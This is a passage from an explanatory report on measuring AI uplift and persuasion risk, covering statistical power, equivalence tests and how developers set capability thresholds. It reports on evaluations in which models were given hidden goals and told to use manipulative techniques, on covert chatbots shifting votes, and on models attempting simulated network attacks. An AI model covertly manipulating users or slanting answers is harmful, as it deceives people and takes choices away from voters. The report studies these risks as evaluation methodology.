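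Real trials exclude such people on purpose. Hong and colleagues admitted nobody with more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques, and for most weapon types Gupta and colleagues excluded people who had finished a relevant degree. Hong and colleagues checked whether AI helped some novices more than others, such as those with better reasoning scores or more knowledge of biology, and found no clear difference. But they could check this only for cell culture, and only among people with little experience.

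There is some evidence that people with training gain more from AI help. Google DeepMind reports that outside testers who tried Gemini 3 Pro on chemical and biological scenarios found that it could save time for technically trained users but had minimal and sometimes negative value for others. A trained user is more likely to notice a wrong answer and to know what to ask next. However, saving time is a weaker benefit than making something possible, and this was a red-teaming exercise without a randomized comparison.

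At the other extreme, some people could not succeed at all without AI. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. If someone's performance without AI is zero, any improvement with AI makes the ratio infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that the model needs the closest scrutiny. This warning is more useful for a complete task than for a single step, because someone who becomes able to do the first step may still have no chance at the second.

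### How many people try

The expected number of completed attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If 100 people attempt the ten-step chain at 60% per step, the chance that at least one completes it is 45%. At 65% per step, it is 74%. Doubling the attempts to 200 without any gain in skill would raise the chance from 45% to 70%, nearly the same effect.

Researchers learn little from a trial about the number of attempts, because they recruit people and pay them to try. AI might increase that number by making success seem more likely, or by getting people past the first obstacles. Hong and colleagues found that more of the AI users started the tasks, but their participants, unlike someone planning a crime, had nothing to fear from starting.

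The number of attempts also affects whom to worry about. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models a population with many weak actors and a few powerful ones, such as governments. When an attack needs many steps, the perpetrator is likely to be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

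Suppose an attack has ten steps, and 10,000 amateurs each have a 40% chance of succeeding at each step, while ten skilled teams each have a 90% chance. The amateurs would complete about one attack and the teams about three and a half. If the attack had only five steps, the amateurs would complete about 102 and the teams about six. An AI system that performs half the steps itself could therefore shift the danger from skilled teams to amateurs more than one that makes every step slightly easier.

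When an attack still requires many steps, small skilled groups deserve more attention than they get in trials of novices. A group can give each step to the member who is best at it, so it is less likely than a lone actor to face a step it can't do. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson, who argue that the field concentrates on lone actors and neglects terrorist groups and states.

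### Do partial gains become completed attacks?

Sceptics can point out that AI's help with parts of a task has often failed to produce a finished result. In the laboratory trial, the AI group led on 21 of 22 steps but completed the core tasks no more often than the other group. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar pattern in ordinary work, where scientists report using AI heavily but benefiting less from it in the laboratory. In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. However, that model is now a year old, and the newer challenges may have been harder at every step.

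A real attack also needs more steps than the trials included. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the separate tasks into one project. Each additional step lowers the chance of full success, and AI may give little help with some of them.

The case for concern starts with the nine novices who completed all the core tasks in eight weeks. Five of them did so without AI, so the chain was difficult but not impossible. When only one person in 15 succeeds, a trial of this size can't distinguish no effect from a doubling of the success rate, and a doubling would matter if enough people tried. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a model that helps someone past a catastrophic threshold is a worse mistake than a false alarm. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological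 Weapons Risk*, go further, arguing that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. But a model's ability to give guidance is evidence about some of the steps, and the laboratory trial tested whether novices could act on such guidance.

The trial may also understate what a determined person could do with AI. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Righetti still thinks the trial showed a lower risk than most experts had inferred from biology tests.

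The sceptical reading is better supported for novices using mid-2025 models. It is much weaker as a forecast because, according to the reanalysis, many failures came from bad advice that newer models no longer give. Nobody has yet repeated the trial with those models, and Righetti wants new studies of how much AI helps experts.

Forecasters expect overall risk to rise less than proportionally with novices' success. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people, some experts in biology or biosecurity and some "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Afterwards, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% for the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000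 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage.

The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of AI users finished, compared with 5% of the internet group. They put the outbreak risk then at 0.7%, so novices' success rose fivefold while the risk only about doubled. The 0.7% figure is what we would get if novices accounted for a third of the 0.3% risk and the rest, including laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people, stayed the same. But the rest might not stay the same, because a model good enough to help novices this much would probably help skilled people too.

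## What can a study that finds little or no effect rule out?

The laboratory trial of novices found no significant difference between people with and without AI, but it was too small to show that AI made no difference. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, by convention less than 5% of the time. In a small study, even a large effect can fail to meet this standard. "No significant effect" means only that the data don't clearly exclude zero. Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues note in *Improving Inferences about Null Effects with Bayes Factors and Equivalence Tests* that researchers often take it to mean that there is no effect.

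When Velez and colleagues treated a basic income as a ballot measure, their covert chatbot shifted the vote by 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The data don't rule out a shift as large as 3.7 points, which matters to anyone who wants to call the chatbot safe. They do rule out a covert effect of 10 points, which someone might have feared after seeing the 21-point effect of an open conversation.

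The upper end is the largest plausible effect, but an estimate of expected harm should average over the whole range of plausible effects. Here, that average is about the same as the harm from a 1-point shift.

### How small an effect can a study detect?

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find, which in most fields means with 80% probability. Statisticians call that probability the study's power.

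For a yes-or-no outcome, it takes three steps to work out. If a share p of people say yes, the variance of one person's answer is p(1 − p). With n people in each of two arms, the difference between the arms has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of √(2p(1 − p)/n). The estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and for 80% of estimates to get that far, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line. So

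minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

With 2,000 people per arm and p at 50%, the standard error is 1.58 points and the minimum detectable effect is 4.4 points. The table also shows what an effect of each size would do in the earlier worked example, where the chatbot reached 10% of voters.

| People per arm | Minimum detectable effect | Added chance of winning a toss-up |
|---|---|---|
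| 200 | 14 points | 26 points |
| 2,000 | 4.4 | 9 |
| 39,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 3.9 million | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people. A trial with 2,000 people per arm is large for AI research, but it would often miss an effect big enough to change the outcome of one toss-up in 12.

Researchers can estimate an effect more precisely with the same number of participants by adjusting for information collected beforehand. If participants' earlier answers have a correlation of 0.7 with their final ones, adjusting for them halves the sample needed. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's views on a basic income. Finer measurement also helps. The yes-or-no version of their outcome would have needed more than twice as many participants to match the precision of their three-question scale.

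The scale also gives a tighter upper limit on the effect than the ballot measure does. The upper end of its interval was 0.069 standard deviations. If opinions follow a normal curve, half of people support the proposal and everyone moves equally, a shift of that size would take 2.8% of people from one side to the other, compared with an upper limit of 3.7% from the ballot measure. The 2.8% figure would be too low if undecided people moved more than others.

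### Facebook's voting experiments

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial that included every adult American who opened Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a reminder to vote, with a link to polling places, a button marked "I Voted" and photos of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the photos, and 613,000 saw no reminder. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public records of who had voted.

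Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw the reminder with photos than among those who saw no reminder, with a standard error of 0.17. Bond and colleagues estimate that this direct effect produced about 60,000 extra votes. They suggest that earlier studies may have found no effect from online appeals because their samples were too small to detect one of this size.

Even this experiment was barely large enough. The control group held only 1% of users, roughly 63,000 of whom were matched to voting records, and the size of the smaller group limits how precise a comparison can be. The minimum detectable effect was 2.8 times the standard error of 0.17, or about 0.48 points, which is larger than the effect the experiment found. Splitting the matched users equally between the two groups would have lowered it to about 0.1 points.

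Turnout among users who saw the reminder without photos was the same as in the control group. The standard error was 0.28 points, so the confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.55 points. This result alone can't rule out that the plain reminder had as large an effect as the version with photos. Comparing the two versions directly, which again gave a difference of 0.39 points, provides better evidence that the photos mattered.

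The trial also measured whether the reminder influenced the friends of people who received it. For each close friend who received the reminder with photos, a user was 0.22 points more likely to vote. Users had about ten close friends on average, and Bond and colleagues estimate that this influence produced another 280,000 votes, more than four times the direct effect. Other Facebook friends had no detectable influence on voting. The indirect figure is fairly uncertain. When the researchers randomly reshuffled who had received the reminder, 95% of the resulting per-friend effects were between −0.18 and 0.17 points, so the observed effect was only slightly outside the range expected by chance.

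The reminder went to supporters of every party, so many of the 340,000 extra votes would have cancelled each other out. A company that showed it only to one party's supporters would have had more influence on election results.

In 2012 the researchers repeated the experiment during a presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) matched 15 million users to voting records and found turnout of 74.08% with the messages and 73.91% without. The difference of 0.17 points was not statistically significant, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.40. After the researchers adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated that the messages produced about 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends.

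The adjustment made a non-significant result significant, but it raised the upper end of the interval only from 0.40 to 0.44. It would have changed a reader's conclusion about whether the messages "worked" but hardly changed their view of how large the effect might be.

### Testing whether an effect is small enough

Researchers can show that an effect is tolerably small by reversing the usual test. In an equivalence test, they first set the size at which an effect would start to matter, then try to reject the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large (Lakens, Scheel and Isager, 2018, *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*). The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against a limit in each direction. Medical researchers use equivalence tests to check, for example, that a cheaper drug is neither worse nor better than an existing one, as *Absence of evidence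 is not evidence of absence* explains.

For a harm, usually only one direction matters. A study can then rule out an effect as large as a chosen limit, at the 5% level, if the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is below that limit. For the covert chatbot that sum is 1 + (1.645 × 1.36), or 3.2 points, so the experiment can rule out an effect of 4 points but not one of 3. Researchers have to choose the limit before they see the data, because afterwards they could always pick one that the result meets.

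Conventional labels for effect sizes are a poor basis for setting the limit. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) propose that psychologists call a correlation of 0.05 "very small" for explaining a single event. In a study with two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no outcome that splits evenly overall, that correlation is a difference of 5 percentage points between the groups. In the worked example, a difference of that size would raise a candidate's chance of winning a toss-up by 10 percentage points.

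Comparing an effect with those found in other studies provides useful context, but it doesn't settle whether the effect matters either. Velez and colleagues describe their effect as similar to that of campaign advertisements on how favorably people view candidates, which other researchers have called small. An effect that is typical of its field can still change an election. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* objects that such comparisons ignore a study's own setting, participants and methods.

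The limit should come from the threshold in the world, by running the density rule backwards. Someone first decides how much extra chance of a changed result is acceptable. For a push that favors one candidate,

largest tolerable shift = acceptable increase in chance / (2 × reach × density at the threshold).

Suppose the acceptable increase is 1 percentage point in a toss-up, and the forecast of the margin has a standard deviation of 4 points, as before. The last column of the table gives the number of people per arm needed for an 80% chance of passing the test if the true effect is zero.

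| Share of voters reached | Largest tolerable shift | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 points | 1,200 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 124,000 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 3.1 million |

With the same data, the covert chatbot would pass if it reached 1% of voters and fail if it reached 10%. If half of voters use a system, hardly anyone but the company that runs it could carry out a large enough trial. Other assessors would need finer measures of opinion, or evidence that the system reaches fewer people or that the contest isn't close.

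Vaccaro and colleagues recommend designing uplift studies to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement. They also recommend 95% power instead of 80%, which requires about two-thirds more participants. The laboratory trial of novices excludes a fivefold improvement in the completion rate, since the upper end of its interval was 2.62, but it doesn't exclude a doubling. A fivefold limit would be far too lenient where many people might attempt an attack.

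### Looking beyond the average

A small average effect may come from a small effect on everyone or a large effect on a few. Funder and Ozer mention a program to improve students' attitudes to learning that raised grades by an average of a tenth of a point. The statistician Andrew Gelman noted that the same average would result if a tenth of the students gained a full point and the rest gained nothing. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* (Primbs, Pennington and colleagues, 2022) repeats another researcher's example of bulletproof vests, which greatly improve survival among people who are shot but barely change the death rate in a population where almost nobody is shot.

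Effects away from the mean matter most when each person has their own threshold, as with attackers who succeed or fail individually. Researchers can then compare the two arms at the median and the 90th percentile, for example, as well as at the mean. If AI helps only the most able participants, the 90th percentile will rise while the median does not change.

Comparing the extremes of two groups takes more participants than comparing their averages, because few observations lie near the extremes. If scores follow a normal curve, estimating a change at the 90th percentile as precisely as a change in the mean takes about three times as many participants, and at the 99th percentile about 14 times as many. The people most likely to complete a dangerous task may be rarer than one in 100.

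Comparing the spread of outcomes in the two arms requires a much smaller sample. In an earlier example, an influence pushed half of all cases up and half down, which left the average unchanged but increased the standard deviation by a tenth. A trial with about 860 people per arm would have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, so most trials large enough to estimate an average with useful precision could also check for a change in spread.

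None of these comparisons shows which individuals changed. If a chatbot raises some people's scores and lowers those of an equal number, so that the two groups trade places, the distribution may look the same as before. To find out who responds, researchers have to group participants by a characteristic measured in advance.

Subgroup analysis also needs large samples. If researchers split a sample into two equal halves, the difference between the effects in the two halves has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times as many. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 among those who had not. The difference was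 not significant (p = 0.38), and that p-value implies that the study would usually have detected a gap only if it was at least 0.12 standard deviations, about three times the gap they found. We can't tell from this result whether trust makes people easier to persuade.

Testing many subgroups also raises the risk of false positives. Velez and colleagues looked at 17 subgroups. With 17 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 58%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which would nearly double the sample needed to detect a given effect. Velez and colleagues used a milder method that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

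Vaccaro and colleagues want safety researchers to report results with and without correction for multiple comparisons, and to be lenient when correcting, because a strict correction can hide a real danger. That makes sense for deciding what to study next. But a single uncorrected result among 17 is weak evidence that a particular group is at risk, and a new trial of that group would be a better basis for action.

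### The dispute over small effects in psychology

Psychologists have argued for years about whether to take small effects seriously. Funder and Ozer defend them with an example from baseball. Batting skill correlates only about 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat, but a typical player bats some 550 times a season. Over that many turns, the difference between a good batter and a poor one is worth millions of dollars in salary. Funder and Ozer argue that a small effect can also matter if it reaches many people at once, as when 30 million people see an advertisement.

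Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow add in *Small Effects* (2022) that complex behavior has many causes, so any one of them probably has only a small effect. If so, journals that demand large effects will tend to publish exaggerated ones and overlook the real causes.

In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues agree that researchers shouldn't dismiss an effect for being small, but they worry that psychologists now accept every effect as important. By February 2022, 31 of 48 citations of the paper by Götz and colleagues were used to justify an effect's importance, and none of the citing articles considered why the effect might not matter. Anvari and colleagues want researchers to list the mechanisms that could amplify an effect outside the study, such as repetition and spread between people, and those that could counteract it. For example, people can get used to a repeated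 message, push back against it or return to their earlier state. A researcher who calls an effect unimportant has to make the same kind of argument.

Primbs and colleagues are especially doubtful that small effects accumulate. They note that implicit bias researchers have claimed that the small effects of such bias add up over time, but have neither shown this nor specified how it would happen.

How much a study of AI persuasion can rule out depends on how fast each effect fades. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. If people had one conversation every month and 40% of the accumulated effect always survived to the next, the total would level off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. With weekly conversations and the same steady rate of fading, it would level off at about five times. Both figures assume that later conversations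 work as well as the first. In the covert experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign of accumulation, but they could easily have missed a slow rise in such a small effect.

Funder and Ozer would require an AI evaluation to report an effect in meaningful units, such as votes or completed tasks, with an interval around it, and to use a sample large enough to make that interval narrow. They calculate that distinguishing a correlation of 0.05 from zero takes about 1,500 people. The covert chatbot's effect corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.017. Götz and colleagues would add that a small effect is no reason to leave a finding unpublished or to assume that the researchers failed.

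Anvari and colleagues would require more support for the evaluation's conclusions. To back their remark about close elections, Velez and colleagues would have to estimate how many people would be reached, how quickly the effect would fade, how rival campaigns would respond, and how often elections are close enough for the effect to change the result. A company that called the same effect negligible would need the same estimates.

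This standard is better for threshold harms. Funder and Ozer think it obvious that a slightly more persuasive advertisement matters if 30 million people see it, but that advertisement would not change who wins a landslide election. The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. Funder and Ozer concede that some effects don't accumulate and that psychological theories seldom explain which ones do. In a later paper, *Effect sizes and what to make of them* (2024), Götz and colleagues propose either setting benchmarks that suit the context or giving up benchmarks.

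Studies that find little or no effect don't settle what to assume when nobody knows whether an effect will grow or fade. Primbs and colleagues would not call a small effect meaningful until someone provides evidence or a testable argument that it is. Vaccaro and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is safe, because they consider missing a danger worse than raising a false alarm. Their position is easier to defend for an attack that could kill thousands than for a one-point shift in opinion about a basic income.

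## Where should an AI developer's capability threshold be set?

A developer has to decide which models need stronger safeguards before anyone knows how much harm a small effect will do. The leading companies have written broadly similar thresholds for help with biological weapons, but they disagree on whether to have one for manipulation.

### Does a changed election count as severe harm?

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and it remains exploratory in the current framework (version 3.1, April 2026). The level requires both a substantial change in beliefs and behavior and additional expected harm at severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

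A threshold harm can meet the second condition without the first. Suppose a chatbot changes the votes of one user in a thousand, and this changes who governs. The harm may be severe, but hardly anyone's beliefs have changed substantially, so an assessor could conclude that the model is below the capability threshold.

The table compares Google's level with other current rules.

| Rule | What counts as serious harm | Does a changed election fit? |
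|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Possibly |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Hardly, and OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion |
| Anthropic's policy (April 2026) | Mainly catastrophes from chemical or biological weapons and from AI that automates research | No |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No |
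| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Significant harm from manipulative techniques | Doubtful |
| EU Code of Practice | Manipulation of large populations, including harm to democratic processes | Yes |

Google's wording could cover harm to an election, since Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro lists the degradation of democracy among the harms that manipulation could cause. Google also has lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, but only for weapons and for AI research and misalignment. Changing the result of a council election would probably count as significant rather than severe harm, and Google has no tracked level for manipulation.

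When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, it said it would handle the risk through its rules for models and products, including limits on political campaigning. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues listed cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research as the risks that the main companies track. Some developers still test for manipulation, including xAI, whose *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers it alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

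A changed election could easily cost more than California's $1 billion threshold. If the better candidate's victory were worth $10 to each citizen, as in Edlin and colleagues' example, the wrong result would cost the United States about $3.4 billion. But this loss isn't property damage. The law also covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping to make weapons or escaping its developer's control, and political persuasion isn't one of them.

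Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques if they cause significant harm or are likely to. A slight shift in one voter's view of a tax hardly counts as significant harm to that voter. But Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that low-level harm to individuals may still add up to large-scale harm to society. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses this more directly by asking developers of the most capable models to assess manipulation of whole populations. Those developers still decide how much risk is acceptable.

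Google argues against very costly security for manipulative models on the grounds that the harm would develop slowly and society can defend itself. This argument is more convincing for gradual changes in opinion than for elections, because people can correct a false belief over several years but can rarely rerun a vote.

### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion gives people evidence they can weigh for themselves.

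Nine studies tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India, on topics in public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100, then either talked with the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards. For some participants, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. For others, it had the same kind of hidden goal but was told not to deceive or make things up. Everyone then gave a final rating and had two chances to act on it, one by making a commitment in principle and the other by committing money.

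The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behavior. Results differed by topic and country, so a developer can't assume that a model that had little effect in a British health study would have little effect in an Indian election.

The researchers also counted how often models used manipulative techniques, and found that models that manipulated more often did not consistently change more minds. They had thought the count might predict success, which would have let developers estimate a model's influence from transcripts before releasing it. The finding limits what developers can learn from tests of willingness alone. For example, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, measures how often models try to persuade people of conspiracy theories and other extreme views.

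The studies count any change of belief or behavior as success, whether manipulation or honest argument caused it. This is the right measure for an election, because a vote changed by manipulation affects the result as much as one changed by honest argument. The chatbots in the British experiments on 707 issues persuaded best by making many factual claims, so a test for manipulative techniques alone would have missed much of their influence.

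The comparison group's cards also favored one side, so the effect looks smaller than it would against no persuasion at all. The studies therefore measure how much more a conversation persuades people than something like a leaflet does. That figure is relevant if the chatbot replaces a leaflet, but too low if it reaches people who would otherwise have read nothing.

Google DeepMind (2026) says these evaluations are the foundation for how it tests its models for manipulation. For the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the company relied on a study of 610 people in the UK. It concluded that the model was more effective than the cards, but "shows no significant uplift versus prior models" and did not reach the alert thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there was no evidence that it was more successful.

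Google DeepMind reports the result as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a change with the chatbot to the odds with the cards. An assessor can't put this directly into an election estimate, because the size of the increase depends on the starting rate. An odds ratio of 1.5 could mean a rise from 50% to 60%, or from 5% to 7.3%.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, including independent testing, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro.

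### When each model is compared with the last

A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor can miss a large change that happens gradually. Suppose the share of people who are persuaded after talking with a model rises by 2 percentage points with each new model. For each comparison, the developer tests each of the two models on 421 new people, the number who talked with a chatbot in the Gemini 3 Pro study, and about half of them change their minds.

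A test of that size has only about a 9% chance of detecting a 2-point difference as statistically significant. Over five releases, there is about a 63% chance that none of the five comparisons will be significant, even though the last model persuades a share of people 10 percentage points higher than the first. Comparing the first and last models directly would detect the difference about 83% of the time.

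Developers have reason to compare new models with old ones, because full assessments are expensive and companies train many slightly different versions of a model. If a new version is no more capable than one that has already passed, repeating every test adds little information.

Google's framework partly guards against gradual change. The company decides whether a version needs a new assessment by comparing it with the last version that was fully assessed, so several small gains can together trigger new tests. It also defines its manipulation level against a world without generative AI, a baseline that doesn't change as models improve. The finding of "no significant uplift versus prior models" has neither protection, so a developer shouldn't count it as separate evidence that a model is safe. The developer could keep one early model as a permanent comparison and report how large a difference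 each test rules out.

Changing the threshold can have the same effect as changing the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for weapons. The later Gemini 3 Pro did not, but it was assessed under a revised framework that Google considers better calibrated to real-world harm. Google kept its safeguards as a precaution. The new method may be better, but outsiders could judge this more easily if developers scored models by both the old and new methods for a while after each revision.

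### When rival models are just as capable

Google may release a model that has reached one of Google's misuse thresholds once the remaining risk is acceptable. One factor it considers is whether a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. If so, Google considers its own release less likely to add much risk. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI similarly takes other developers' behavior into account, under the name "marginal risk."

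The developers reason that if one model refuses to help with an attack, the attacker can try another, so strict safeguards on only one model burden honest users and prevent few attacks. Google says that some protections lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them, and Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem."

But every developer can make this argument about every other, so assessing models one at a time can clear all of them even if together they cause many attacks. Anterola and colleagues warn that companies also face pressure to match the rival with the weakest safeguards. Although the first company to release a dangerous model can't make this argument, its release lets every other company make it.

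The argument for discounting harms that rival models could also cause works best when the person who wants to do harm chooses the model. A political campaign looking for a persuasive chatbot can go to a rival if one company refuses. But voters don't go looking for a slanted chatbot, so if one company removes a hidden slant from its model, its users won't seek out the same slant elsewhere. If five chatbots each serve a fifth of voters and all lean the same way, each adds its own share to the total, so it makes no sense to discount one chatbot's share because its rivals have the same slant.

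Developers could publish one estimate of the risk their model adds given what rivals already offer, and another, for regulators, of the total risk from all such models. It also helps to compare a model with the tools available on a fixed date, so that rivals' later releases don't make its help look smaller. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for example, uses the tools available in 2021.

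### Starting from a tolerable risk

A developer can first decide how much risk is tolerable, then find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but basing most decisions on the capability thresholds.

Anterola and colleagues tried this for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they calculate

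expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

They do this with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences for all types of attack. They then multiply the total by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if any paying developer can access the model, less than 1 if access is restricted, and can be more than 1 if the model is published for anyone to download.

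For a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the researchers estimate that public access would add about $68 billion a year in harm worldwide. To bring this below $1 billion, the threshold they take from California's law, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The researchers say many of the inputs are their own assumptions. Their starting figure for cybercrime without AI is $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), and they ignore the help AI gives defenders. They also compare a yearly total from many small crimes with a legal limit meant for one incident.

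They propose a simpler test for the threshold, under which a model would need stronger safeguards if it could at least sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. In 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so Mythos Preview's higher success rate triggered no safeguards.

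The researchers would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. But with the method they chose, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. A model with a 1% success rate would have a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the threshold, and so does the computing budget, because models often complete more steps with more compute.

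For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence for a numerical estimate. Most tests cover planning and parts of the design work, and researchers have no agreed way to test AI's contribution to some of the later physical stages. The paper does not estimate how many people would attempt such an attack or how many would die, and uses the formula only to show what evidence is missing.

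Defining a threshold in words doesn't avoid this problem. The paper notes that Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether a model had passed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic added that its wording for the higher threshold, taken literally, would already apply to many models. A numerical estimate at least shows which assumptions people disagree about.

### Working backwards from an election

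The same approach gives a limit for elections. All of these inputs are assumptions:

- The most we will tolerate is a 0.1-percentage-point increase in the chance of a changed winner.
- The race is a toss-up, and the forecast of the margin has a standard deviation of 4 points.
- A chatbot that favors one candidate reaches 20% of voters.
- Every vote it gains comes from the rival candidate.

Near a tie, each 0.01 points of margin adds about 0.1 percentage points to the favored candidate's chance of winning, so the chatbot may move the margin by at most 0.01 points. A voter who switches counts twice in the margin, so at most 0.005% of all voters may switch. Only a fifth of voters use the chatbot, so the limit is 0.025% of its users, or an average shift of 0.025 percentage points per exposed voter.

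In an electorate of 100 million, this means at most 5,000 of the 20 million people exposed may switch. The one-point shift that Velez and colleagues measured for their covert chatbot is 40 times the limit.

The table shows how the limit depends on the assumptions. The last column gives the trial size needed for an 80% chance of ruling out an effect above the limit if the true effect were zero.

| Tolerated increase | Reach | Forecast for the favored candidate | Permitted shift | People per arm |
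|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 20% | Level | 0.025 points | 50 million |
| 0.1 | 1% | Level | 0.5 | 124,000 |
| 1 | 20% | Level | 0.25 | 490,000 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 8 points behind | 0.18 | 930,000 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 12 points behind | 1.7 | 10,000 |

No developer can run a trial with 100 million people before releasing a model. Even after release, the company would have to expose tens of millions of voters to a possible slant to measure it, which could itself change an election. If one candidate leads by 12 points, however, an ordinary large trial could show that the effect is tolerable.

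Tolerating an increase of 0.1 percentage points is a value judgment. If a changed result cost each of 340 million citizens $10, an added chance of 0.1 percentage points would have an expected cost of $3.4 million. At $1,000 per citizen, the expected cost would be $340 million. Most people would accept the first expected cost more readily than the second.

It is also unclear whether changing an election's winner is a harm. If a slant is as likely to elect the better candidate as the worse one, its expected effect on how well the country is governed may be zero. But even if the new government turns out well, a company or its client would have wronged voters by taking a choice that belonged to them. None of the casualty or dollar figures in current rules measures that wrong.

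### Would the same limit catch newspapers?

A limit of 0.025 points would catch much ordinary political communication. In Chen and colleagues' cost comparison, even the most pessimistic expert's figure implied that an online video would move 0.05% of viewers, twice the limit. Facebook's 2010 reminder raised turnout by 0.39 points. If Facebook had shown it to 20% of voters, all of them supporters of one party, it would have exceeded the tolerated risk almost eightfold. Newspapers endorse candidates, and television channels with a political slant reach millions of people every night. Few democracies would want a regulator to ban all this, and many constitutions would forbid such a ban.

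Accurate information can also change votes. A chatbot that correctly explains a candidate's record may shift some readers' support by several points. Under a limit on the size of the effect, this would count as a danger, and a developer could comply most easily by making its chatbot useless for political questions.

Supporters of a special rule for AI can argue that a chatbot's influence is easier to hide and control than a newspaper's. Readers usually know which side a newspaper is on, and its rivals can read and answer what it prints. A chatbot's answers are private, and one hidden instruction can change millions of them in a day. But some television channels also reach a large share of voters, and their owners can change the editorial line. So a rule that applies only to AI needs to be about hidden, one-sided influence, not the size of the effect alone.

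Election officials already handle one small, one-sided influence this way. Candidates can gain a few votes from being first on the ballot, so several US states rotate the order of names between districts. The advantage remains, but it no longer goes to the same candidate everywhere.

### What a developer can limit instead

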